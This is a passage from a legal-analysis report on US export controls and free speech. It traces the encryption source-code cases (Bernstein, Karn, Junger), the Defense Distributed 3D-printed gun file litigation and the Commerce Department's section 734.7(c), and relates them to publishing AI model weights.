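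The opinion accepted that the government had a serious interest in keeping some cryptographic information from foreign powers. It objected to the breadth of the rules and their lack of safeguards, such as a prompt decision and quick court review. A narrower licensing system with those safeguards might have been acceptable. The opinion did not bind the courts, but it made licensing publications harder for the department to defend.

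A footnote in the ITAR of the time put the burden of obtaining approval on anyone who wanted to publish technical data. In a 1980 newsletter, the State Department's licensing office said that the footnote did not require review before publication. State removed the footnote in 1984.

### The 2015 proposal

In June 2015, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed to replace the list of routes with a general definition close to the EAR's. The new text would have covered software as well as information, and it named posting on public websites. But controlled material would not have entered the public domain unless one of four authorities had approved its release:

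- the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls;
- the Defense Department's Office of Security Review;
- a government contracting body with the power to allow publication;
- another US official with that power.

The proposal also defined making technical data available on a public network as an export. Anyone who posted the data without authorisation would have broken the rules, even if they did not know that a foreigner would read it. Jones Day's *Top Three Revisions to Key ITAR Definitions Proposed by Department of State* (2015) called the need for advance approval a significant qualification to an otherwise more flexible definition.

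Other people who shared the material would have violated the rules only if they knew that the original release was unauthorised. Hosts (Act 2) and people who mirror files (Act 3), for example, could have shared the weights of a missile-guidance model without violating the rules until the State Department wrote to tell them that the release was unauthorised. Sharing the weights again after that would have been a violation.

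The State Department maintained that the approval requirement was "not new" and only made an existing obligation explicit. That claim is hard to reconcile with what the department did in 1980 and 1984. But it had already applied the same reading to Defense Distributed, a company that posted files for 3D-printed guns.

Opponents saw the proposal as a licensing system for speech. The National Rifle Association called it a gag order on discussion of firearms, and Export Law Blog mocked its drafters for seeming barely to have heard of the internet. Readers would also often have had no way of knowing whether technical material online was lawfully public, because such material rarely comes with a record of government approval.

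The State Department never adopted the new definition. The two departments issued final rules together in 2016, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said these covered only some of the terms that needed harmonising. BIS adopted its new definition of "published", while State kept its old list. The current definition of "export" also omits the clause that would have made internet posting an export. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganisation gave the public-domain definition its present number, and the definition still contained all eight routes in February 2026.

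Dropping the 2015 proposal did not settle the dispute, because State had presented it as a description of existing law. A developer of a military model would therefore be unwise to treat the proposal's failure as permission to publish.

### What courts have said

The main decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a California company had given a French firm know-how for making missile components after the State Department refused to license the export. The court worried that the statute, a predecessor of the Arms Export Control Act, could reach ordinary scientific exchange, so it read the law narrowly to cover only technical data that related significantly and directly to specific articles on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to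 know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

The court said that the law, read that way, was neither too broad nor an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reversed the convictions and sent the case back for a new trial. Edler's test would make it hard to prosecute a company for posting a general-purpose model, because the company has no particular recipient whose plans it should have known. The test would help the missile contractor much less, because its network has an obvious military purpose.

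In *United States v. Posey* (1989), a man convicted of conspiring to send military technical data to South Africa argued that the First Amendment barred the government from punishing the export of information that anyone in the United States could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. The court disagreed, reasoning that data that is harmless or useful at home may be dangerous abroad, and that the government should not have to empty public libraries before it can restrict exports.

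*Posey* counts against the view that public availability is a complete constitutional defence, but it did not abolish the public-domain exclusion in the regulations. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), which involved an engineer who tried to send naval technology to China, the same court again rejected a First Amendment challenge. But it treated prosecutors as having to prove that his documents were not in the public domain.

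All three defendants dealt with particular foreign recipients. None had published the information for everyone, which is what a developer does when it posts weights and what concerned the Justice Department in its 1978 opinion. The government's power to stop a private sale of missile know-how is therefore fairly weak evidence of its power to require a licence for a public download page.

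## What did the encryption cases decide about code as speech?

The encryption cases of the 1990s established that source code can be speech, but they did not settle whether the government may require a licence to publish it. The best-known ruling against the government, in *Bernstein*, has no legal force because the court withdrew it. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding in four states, but the judges sent the licensing question back to the trial court. The government won *Karn v. Department of State* in 1996, but no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

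Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger wanted to share code with anyone interested, unlike the defendants in *Edler*, *Posey* and *Chi Mak*. They sued rather than publish first and risk prosecution.

### Snuffle and the demand for a licence

Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The ITAR then controlled software that kept information secret, but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short, fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, because a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a published hash function. Snuffle showed how to do this in a program that filled fewer than four printed pages. The program left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

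In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered the source code for Snuffle, his encryption method, and an academic paper about it. The department replied that Snuffle was a defense article and that he needed a licence to export it. He asked again in 1993, listing the paper, the encryption program, the decryption program and two sets of English instructions as separate items. The department answered that all five were defense articles. Bernstein believed he needed a licence to teach Snuffle, present it at a conference or post it to an online discussion group, because each could disclose it to foreigners.

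The ITAR's public-domain exclusion did not help him because it covered only technical data, and the department had classified the program as a defense article.

Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June, the department wrote that its decisions had covered only the two programs, and it later confirmed that the ITAR did not cover the paper. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her first ruling in the case, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. She found it "disquieting" that the government had apparently treated an academic paper as a defense article for nearly two years and changed its position only after Bernstein sued.

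### The trial court's rulings of 1996 and 1997

In that first ruling, in April 1996, Patel refused to dismiss the case. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the Munitions List, but she held that it does not bar them from deciding whether the licensing system is constitutional.

The government argued that Snuffle was conduct, not speech, because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Patel found no meaningful difference between a high-level programming language and German or French. She pointed out that the First Amendment protects recipes and do-it-yourself manuals even though they are useful too. She also compared code to a player-piano roll, which directs an instrument rather than a musician.

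She went further and described object code as a kind of language, but her holding covered only source code. In a footnote, she left open whether low-level languages, those closest to machine instructions, are speech.

In December 1996, Judge Patel held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the ITAR's licensing requirements for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ruled this way because the licensing system had inadequate procedural safeguards.

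By then the rules were already changing. On 15 November, President Clinton had ordered the transfer of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002) issued its rule on 30 December. Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rule. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997) describes what it did:

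- It added entries to the Commerce Control List for encryption hardware, software and technology, and required a licence for every destination except Canada.
- It withdrew the EAR's exclusions for published material, fundamental research and educational information from encryption software.
- It created the special definition under which posting such software online can be an export.
- It left printed books outside the EAR, even if they contained encryption source code, but controlled the same code on a disk or CD-ROM.

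Patel called the note about books and disks "intriguing if somewhat baffling". Clinton's order might have explained the distinction, since it said the government was controlling encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not its value as information. But anyone could turn the printed code into software on a disk by scanning it or typing it in. The Commerce Department recognized this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

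In August 1997 Patel held that the new rules were also an unconstitutional prior restraint. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She suspended the injunction within weeks while the government appealed, so it had little effect. In a 1999 statement preserved by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Justice Department reminded exporters that they still needed licences to post encryption software.

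### How the Ninth Circuit panel reasoned

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an appeals panel of Judges Fletcher, Bright and Nelson ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

She first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing system as a whole without applying for a licence. Under Supreme Court precedent, he could if the rules gave officials wide discretion over speech and had a close enough connection to expression. The discretion was clearly wide, because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific guidance.

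Fletcher connected source code to expression by stressing that people write it partly for other people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until a compiler has translated it. Cryptographers had testified that they used source code to set out their methods precisely and to let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had offered no contrary evidence.

The government's main reply was that code, unlike a blueprint or a recipe, can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Judge Fletcher thought this misdescribed source code, which must be compiled before a computer can run it. Her more important objection was that, under the government's argument, even slight "direct functionality" would remove protection from code, however expressive it was. She noted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give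 the government power to license speech.

The government also compared its rules to general laws such as building codes, which an official might abuse to punish a newspaper, though the opportunity rarely arises. Fletcher disagreed, because the encryption rules regularly put scientific writing in front of officials. Some people in the field were already censoring themselves for fear of harming their future licence applications.

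Having decided that Bernstein could bring the challenge, she tested the system against *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court decision on film censorship. It sets three conditions for a licensing scheme that restrains speech:

1. The restraint lasts only for a brief, specified period.
2. The applicant can get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor has to go to court and prove that suppression is justified.

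The rules required a decision within 90 days or a referral to the President, but set no deadline after a referral. An internal appeal had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The system therefore failed the first two conditions, and Fletcher did not need to decide whether the third applied.

This reasoning is much more about how the government licensed publication than about whether it had good reasons to control encryption. All three judges agreed that whether the rules were a prior restraint did not depend on their purpose. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and court review would have answered most of the majority's objections. The Justice Department's own lawyers had suggested much the same about the ITAR in 1978.

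### What the panel left open

The majority expressed no opinion on object code. Snuffle did not involve any, and the court had no evidence that cryptographers used object code to communicate. Fletcher added that much software is surely not expressive. That reservation matters for model weights because nobody writes or reads them as text.

She also did not decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so the case did not test the narrow exception for such emergencies that some justices described in the Pentagon Papers case.

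The order was broader than the reasoning. The majority assumed that the Commerce Department would have wanted to keep its controls on encryption hardware, object code and technology even without those on source code. But the rules tied all of these together through shared definitions, and the majority refused to rewrite them line by line, so it upheld the whole of Patel's declaration, which protected Bernstein's publishing of related technology as well as his source code.

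Judge Myron Bright joined the opinion but conceded that source code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect that function. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who received it wanted to protect their messages, not study the method. He therefore concluded that exporting it, unlike handing out leaflets, was not conduct that people usually associate with expression. He accepted that academics like Bernstein sometimes use code expressively, and would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work. The judges disagreed partly about whether to focus on the scientists who discuss code or on everyone who downloads it.

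### Why the ruling binds no one

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges, known as an *en banc* court. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug announced that a majority of the eligible judges had voted to grant one, and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Lawyers can still quote the opinion for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it. Patel's rulings do not bind other judges either, because she sat in a trial court.

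The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department largely dropped the licence requirement for publicly available encryption source code, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

Court filings show that Bernstein and the government were still litigating in 2002, although *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) says that the State Department settled with him and let him post his work. In January of that year, Bernstein filed a new complaint arguing that even the relaxed rules burdened research. The Justice Department's lawyers, McCallum, Shapiro and colleagues (2002), answered in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* that he was relying on his own literal reading of the rules. They had reviewed four of his programs and said that none was subject to encryption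 licensing.

At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said that the government did not want researchers at conferences to email it every time they changed an algorithm, and that commercial book publishers did not need licences. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

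Accounts of the dismissal differ. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the case was dismissed on 8 July for lack of standing, meaning Bernstein had not shown an injury that entitled him to sue. His website, cr.yp.to, says the case was not ripe, meaning the dispute was still hypothetical, and he announced the result only on 15 October. By both accounts, he lost because the government was no longer threatening to stop him.

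Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had kept changing the rules to derail the case (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*). The changes gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but they also let the government avoid a binding decision on whether it could have refused him.

### Karn: a printed book and a disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested whether the State Department treated printed and electronic source code differently while encryption was still under the ITAR. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* (1994) included pages of source code for well-known ciphers. When Karn asked about the book, the department said the ITAR did not cover it because it was in the public domain. When he asked about a disk containing the same source code, the department classified the disk as a defense article and required a licence to export it.

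Karn sued in Washington, DC, and lost in March 1996, about three weeks before Patel's first ruling. Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's decision to classify the disk as a defense article, which left only the constitutional claims for him to decide.

On the First Amendment claim, Richey assumed, without deciding, that the source code was protected speech. He then treated the rule as regulating the code because of what it could do, not because of any ideas it expressed, and applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. The government said the spread of strong encryption would make foreign communications harder to intercept. Richey accepted that the government had an important interest in intercepting them and declined to second-guess the executive's judgement that controlling the disk would serve that interest.

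*Karn* shows how the government can win even if code is speech. The Bernstein panel focused on the discretion and delay in the licensing system, while Richey focused on the government's purpose and deferred to it on national security. He did not think the book's existence proved that controlling the disk was irrational. A foreign reader could type in the code from the page, but that takes time and introduces mistakes, and the government could argue that even a small obstacle was worth keeping.

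In January 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back because responsibility for encryption had moved to the Commerce Department. The court did not decide whether Richey was right about the First Amendment. His ruling, like Patel's, is a trial court decision that other judges may follow or ignore.

### Junger: source code is speech in four states

Peter Junger taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export his printed textbook without a licence, but that the programs needed one.

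The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against Junger in 1998. Gwin thought encryption source code was "inherently functional", like hardware built to do the same job. He reasoned that people usually exported it to transfer that function, not to communicate ideas. Judge Nelson relied on this decision in his *Bernstein* dissent the following year.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed Gwin's decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people also cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

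The Sixth Circuit said that a court should consider what encryption code does when it weighs the government's interest in regulating it, and it pointed to intermediate scrutiny as the test. National security could outweigh the interest in free exchange, but the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. The evidence did not settle either point, and the Commerce Department had relaxed its rules three months earlier, so the court sent the case back for Gwin to reconsider under the new rules.

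*Junger*'s holding that source code is protected speech binds federal trial courts in the Sixth Circuit's four states and later Sixth Circuit panels. The judges did not decide whether object code is protected, or whether requiring a licence for source code is constitutional. After Patel dismissed *Bernstein*, *Junger* was the leading case on the right to publish cryptography, as a law professor acknowledged in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). That professor had doubted that Junger should sue, because a law course seemed to need source code much less than a mathematician's research did.

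The legal scholar Orin Kerr, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, criticised the Sixth Circuit's test because it would make everything speech. Letting someone take a padlock apart may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. This is a good objection to the court's one-sentence explanation but a weaker one to the result, because the court had evidence about how programmers use code, and First Amendment protection did not mean that Junger would necessarily win.

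Rozenshtein also warns against reducing these cases to the slogan "code is speech". He reads *Bernstein* as deciding only that code can be speech. That reading doesn't settle whether a particular file is speech, or whether the government is regulating what the file expresses or what it does.

### How encryption stayed under control after publication

The EAR generally exclude published material, but the Commerce Department's 1996 rule made an exception for published encryption software. That exception remains in section 734.7(b), which keeps published encryption software listed in ECCN 5D002 under the EAR, subject to an exemption that depends on section 742.15(b).

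The government has relaxed the exception several times. McCallum and colleagues describe the changes up to 2002, which used licence exceptions and so left the software subject to the EAR.

| Date | Published source code | Object code compiled from it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Licence needed to post it online where people abroad could reach it | Same |
| January 2000 | No licence needed if the publisher notifies the government by the time of posting | Treatment unclear |
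| October 2000 | Same | No licence needed on similar terms |
| June 2002 | One licence exception covers it, whether or not commercial users must pay royalties | Same exception |
| January 2011 | Still subject to the EAR, under the licence exception | Outside the EAR if the source code meets the conditions |
| September 2016 | Outside the EAR once the publisher sends the notice | Same as 2011 |
| March 2021 | Notice needed only for "non-standard cryptography" | Follows the source code |

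A publisher gave notice by emailing the code's web address to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, or by sending them a copy. The Justice Department said the government learned from this what encryption it might encounter when it collected foreign intelligence. Exports to countries the United States had designated as sponsors of terrorism remained illegal, but under the 2000 rule, merely posting code online did not count as knowingly exporting it to them.

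That rule did not clearly address object code. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued in October, extended the exception to object code that programmers compiled from eligible source code and gave away. A different licence exception applied if they charged for it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed this object code from the EAR, along with that of published mass-market programs that had gone through the required classification. BIS reasoned that ending its jurisdiction would have "no effect on export control policy" because the rules already allowed people to make such software public, after which anyone could download it.

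The 2011 rule left source code under the EAR. The court cases might suggest roughly the reverse, because judges had been more willing to protect source code than object code. But keeping jurisdiction over source code gave BIS a way to enforce the notice requirement that applied to it. In 2016 BIS moved the requirement to section 742.15(b) and made notice a condition for releasing source code from the EAR.

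### The present duty

A developer who publishes encryption source code today usually does not have to notify anyone. Since March 2021, an email notice has been required only for code that implements non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. Open-source code that uses published, standard encryption is outside the EAR as soon as it is public. A researcher who posts a new cipher, as Bernstein wanted to do, may still need to send the notice.

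The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* is less precise than the regulation. It describes the email as a condition for all publicly available encryption source code and does not mention the 2021 change. The regulation prevails over this guidance, but a cautious developer could still send the email with little effort. Under the same guidance, a new product does not become publicly available just because it incorporates open-source encryption, so its developer has to assess the product as a whole.

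If the notice is required and the developer does not send it, the source code remains subject to the EAR even though everyone can read it. Posting it would then be an export under the special definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, unless the developer took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. For some encryption products, the precautions include:

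- checking the addresses of foreign systems to exclude government users;
- telling recipients that export controls apply;
- making recipients confirm that they understand the controls and that no government will use the software.

In 1996 the Commerce Department made an exception to Section 734.7 for encryption software, and some form of that exception has lasted for thirty years. For the first three years, people needed permission to post code online even if it was legal to print the same code in a book. Section 734.7 therefore does not establish a principle that published software must be free of export controls.

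The encryption cases are weak evidence that a court would accept a similar licence requirement today. Judge Patel rejected the 1996 version, the only appeals court ruling on it no longer counts as precedent, and the government dropped the requirement before another court could rule. The remaining version requires some publishers to send an email and lets everyone download the code. Bernstein's lawyers argued in January 2000 that even compulsory notice was unconstitutional when the law required none for the same code on paper, but no court decided the question.

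## What happened when governments tried to keep gun files off the internet?

In 2013 the State Department made one publisher, Defense Distributed, take down its files for making guns, and for about five years the company posted no new ones. The original files stayed online because other people had already copied them. No appeals court has decided whether the First Amendment protects such files. In 2020 the Commerce Department added an exception to its definition of "published" that keeps some gun files under the EAR even after someone posts them.

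### The Liberator

Defense Distributed is a Texas organisation, led by Cody Wilson, that publishes designs for homemade guns. From late 2012 it posted files for a trigger guard, two receivers, a rifle magazine and the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made mostly of plastic. Anyone could download the files for free and 3D-print the parts.

A receiver is the part of a rifle to which the other parts attach. On an AR-15, the lower receiver is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm, so it normally carries the serial number. Americans could legally make their own lower receivers without serial numbers. The Fifth Circuit stressed in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) that this would stay legal for US citizens whoever won. The dispute was about giving the files to everyone in the world.

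On 8 May 2013 the State Department's export licensing office told the company that it "may have" released technical data without the approval the ITAR required, and that it had to remove the files from public access while the office reviewed them. The office considered posting a file where foreigners could download it to be an export. According to Judge Edith Jones, who later heard the company's appeal, the department had not tried to enforce its rules against internet posting in nearly forty years of arms export controls.

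By then people had downloaded the Liberator about 100,000 times in two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. Wilson agreed to remove the files from his servers but told *Forbes* that removing them from public access "might be an impossible standard". He took them down on a Thursday, and by Friday they were on the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay (Macpherson, 2013, *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay*). Judge Jones put the eventual number of downloads in the hundreds of thousands. These figures don't show how many downloaders were abroad or how many printed a gun.

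Defense Distributed asked the State Department to rule on whether each file was under export control. Under the regulations, applicants were due a preliminary answer within ten working days and could ask for faster treatment after 45 days, but the department took nearly two years. It cleared some files and kept most under control. The company also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that could cut a metal receiver. The department restricted exports of the files the machine used to make the receiver, but not of the machine or its manual.

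### Why the company lost its request for an injunction

In May 2015 Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, sued the State Department and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would let the company post its files while the case went on. To get one, they had to show four things:

- they were likely to win the case;
- they would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair;
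- that harm outweighed the harm an injunction would do to the government;
- an injunction would not damage the public interest.

In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep't of State*, Judge Robert Pitman refused to grant the plaintiffs a preliminary injunction. He accepted that losing constitutional rights would be irreparable harm, but he thought the public interest in national security outweighed that harm. He spent most of his opinion explaining why the plaintiffs would probably lose the case.

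In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, voted two to one to uphold the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. Judge Eugene Davis, writing for the majority, reasoned that wrongly granting the injunction would do more lasting harm than wrongly refusing it. A wrongful refusal would deprive the company of its rights only until it won the case, whereas a wrongful grant would let it post new files, which foreign websites would copy before the government could win. As evidence, Davis pointed to the Liberator files, which were still on The Pirate Bay three years after the company had taken them down.

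Defense Distributed argued that it was absurd to keep it from posting files that were already available elsewhere, such as on The Pirate Bay. The majority replied that the company also wanted to post files it had never released, including those for the Ghost Gunner, so most of the possible harm had not yet happened. The existing copies helped the government stop the new files, even though they weakened the case for controlling the old ones.

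This way of weighing harms favours the government in almost any dispute about digital files, because nobody can reliably recall a file from the internet. The Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers even though they would be impossible to recall once printed. But there the government sought the injunction and had to justify it, whereas here the publisher sought one and had to meet all four requirements.

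Judge Jones dissented, writing that even a short loss of First Amendment rights is irreparable and that this one had already lasted more than three years. She thought the department had misread both the statute and its own regulations, and that requiring its approval was a prior restraint based on the content of the files. She also objected that the department could refuse a licence whenever it thought that "advisable", and that no court could review the refusal. The *Bernstein* panel had found much the same faults in the encryption rules.

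The majority expressly left open whether the files were speech, which level of scrutiny applied, whether posting them was an export, and whether the ITAR imposed an unlawful prior restraint. The Fifth Circuit's *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2017) records that the company did not get the majority vote it needed for a rehearing by the full court. The Supreme Court also declined to take the case, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

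The decision is therefore weak authority on whether the government may control a posted file. It does more to show that a publisher who asks permission first may have to wait until the case ends to publish.

### The 2018 settlement

In April 2018 the government was still arguing in court that 3D-printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. It settled the case that same month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). The State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so the company could post its files, and to send the company a letter authorising publication.

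Officials were already planning to move most ordinary rifles and pistols from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. They had concluded that these guns gave the United States no critical military or intelligence advantage, partly because shops in many countries sold them.

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Seattle to stop the temporary change. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked it in 2018, in *Washington v. U.S. Dep't of State*, and set it aside in November 2019. Defense Distributed had posted its files only briefly in the summer of 2018. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says that "millions of downloads" followed its releases of 2012–13 and 2018.

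From May 2013 until the summer of 2018, the government kept Defense Distributed's new files off the company's website. A letter was enough because Defense Distributed was a known American organisation whose leaders faced fines of more than $1 million and up to twenty years in prison if they ignored it. The Pirate Bay had no such reason to comply. The company's compliance also does not show how many similar designs other people posted during those years.

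### Could the states stop the move to Commerce?

When the two departments proposed the permanent transfer in May 2018, BIS planned to leave its definition of "published" unchanged. Unlike the settlement, the transfer would therefore have let anyone release gun files from control by uploading them.

BIS received nearly 3,000 comments, many objecting to this result. The departments issued their final rules in January 2020, and BIS added section 734.7(c) to its rule, which keeps certain gun files posted online subject to the EAR.

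Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the same day. They wanted the files to stay under the State Department's broader control and complained that Commerce had not followed the proper procedure. Judge Richard Jones thought the states would probably win, mainly because of how BIS had added section 734.7(c). In March 2020 he ordered the State Department to keep control of the gun files but let the rest of the transfer go ahead.

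In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit overturned his order by two votes to one, holding that courts could not review either department's rule. The Arms Export Control Act bars review of the "designation" of items as defense articles, and the majority read that word to include removing an item from the list. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal rules. Without that statute, the states could not overcome the government's immunity from suit. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, thought this let the new system escape proper oversight.

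The states made no free-speech claim, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether section 734.7(c) violates the First Amendment. A publisher could probably still raise that objection, as Bernstein and Karn did against the ITAR.

Commerce took over the gun files on 26 May 2021, when the Ninth Circuit's decision took effect.

### What section 734.7(c) covers

The exception is narrow. As it stands in the eCFR, it covers software or technology that meets all of these conditions:

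- it is for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that falls under one of four entries on the Commerce Control List;
- someone has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code";
- it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that uses it to make the frame, receiver or complete firearm.

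G-code is a list of instructions for moving a machine's tool from point to point, and AMF is a file format for 3D printing. Designers call files like these computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files. A computer-aided design (CAD) file is a model of the object that a designer can view and change. Another program usually has to turn it into machine instructions before anyone can make the object.

If "ready for insertion" covered only CAM files, a publisher could avoid the rule by posting the CAD file and leaving the conversion to the user. BIS tried to prevent this by advising that people need a licence before they post any file that software can convert with "no or minimal" extra work by the operator. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, a 2021 Federal Register notice, repeats this advice.

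| What someone shares | Does section 734.7(c) cover it? |
|---|---|
| G-code for a complete pistol, on a public website | Yes |
| A CAD model of a receiver that software converts almost automatically, on a public website | Yes, according to BIS's guidance |
| A rough CAD model that needs a lot more work, on a public website | Probably not |
| A machine-ready file for an ordinary magazine, on a public website | No; a magazine is not a frame, a receiver or a complete firearm |
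| An online article that explains how to make a receiver | No; a machine cannot use it directly |
| G-code for a receiver, mailed on a USB drive to another American in the United States | No; nobody has posted it |

The second row depends on guidance that goes further than the regulation's wording. A CAD model that still needs conversion is not obviously "ready" for a machine, even if the conversion takes seconds. A publisher could argue this in court, but would risk a penalty if it lost. BIS will classify a file for anyone who asks before posting it.

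The table also shows how much control the government gave up in the transfer. The ITAR had covered technical data in any form, not only machine-ready files. Of the items that Defense Distributed posted in 2012 and 2013, the trigger guard and the magazine would fall outside section 734.7(c) altogether. Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* repeats the states' argument that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" gun files. That is true of many files, but not of a machine-ready Liberator. (Files for fully automatic weapons stayed with the State Department.)

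BIS last amended the section in April 2024, adding entries 0A506, 0A507 and 0A509 to the original firearms entry, 0A501. BIS had given semi-automatic guns their own entries, so without the amendment the exception would presumably no longer have covered many of the guns it was written for. The requirement that a file be ready for a machine did not change.

### How BIS justified the exception

In *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that 3D-printed guns had little military value. It wanted to control the files because foreigners, including terrorists and traffickers, could download them and make untraceable guns. The Export Control Reform Act lists the spread of conventional weapons and acts of terrorism among the dangers that export controls should address, and it calls for flexibility to deal with new threats.

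Some commenters objected that controlling information about making guns was impractical because it was already widely available in books, videos and online forums. Others said that the First Amendment protected it. BIS accepted that such information was "often widely available" and left most of it uncontrolled. The controls covered only information for making complete firearms, frames and receivers, in line with the federal Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm. BIS also said that the rule would not stop people from publishing books or magazines.

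BIS concluded that limiting the distribution of the remaining files did not violate the First Amendment. It called these machine-ready files "functional in nature" because they can cause a machine to turn physical material into a gun, and it distinguished that function from communication. People could still discuss the files and the ideas behind them.

The trial judge in *Junger* and the dissenting judge in *Bernstein* had drawn a similar line, but the appeals court in each case rejected it for encryption source code. The government has a better argument with G-code. Few people read it to learn how a gun works, and it is closer to object code, which neither appeals court ruled on. The argument is weaker for a CAD model, because designers study, change and discuss models.

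The exception does not follow the distinction consistently, though. BIS confirmed that people in the United States could give each other CAM files by hand or by mail. A file makes the same gun whether it comes on a USB drive or from a website, so function cannot be the only reason for the rule. BIS's other reason was that the internet makes distribution easy and untraceable, and gives foreigners access that domestic mail would not. That is a sensible reason for an export control, but people also use the internet for speech, so a court would have to decide whether the restriction went too far.

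Section 734.7(c) is a second rule, after the one for encryption, that keeps a file subject to the EAR even after it is posted online. Neither rule has survived a full First Amendment challenge, so section 734.7(c) is better evidence that BIS can write such a rule than that courts will uphold it.

### State bans on sharing gun files

Export rules do not cover sharing between Americans within the United States, and the Fifth Circuit majority had no doubt that the company could lawfully publish the files to US citizens alone. Some states passed their own laws.

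New Jersey acted first against Defense Distributed itself. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing gun files for use by New Jersey residents, arguing that this was negligent and created a public nuisance. The company took the files off its website by 31 July, then sold them by mail on USB drives and memory cards until November.

That month New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The ban applies when the recipient is in the state and has no gun manufacturer's licence. The law defines "distribute" to include publishing, sharing, offering and making available online, so it can cover the first posting of a file (Act 1), a website that keeps offering it (Act 2) and someone who passes on a copy (Act 3). A separate clause bans unlicensed people from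 printing guns, which is one way of using a file (Act 4). The clause on distribution does not ban keeping a file.

Washington State's law bans sending a printable gun file to a person who may not legally possess firearms, according to the state Attorney General's Office.

Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors. It refuses everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The export rules and New Jersey's law have changed how the company distributes its files, though screening does not control what customers do with their copies.

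### The Third Circuit's test for code

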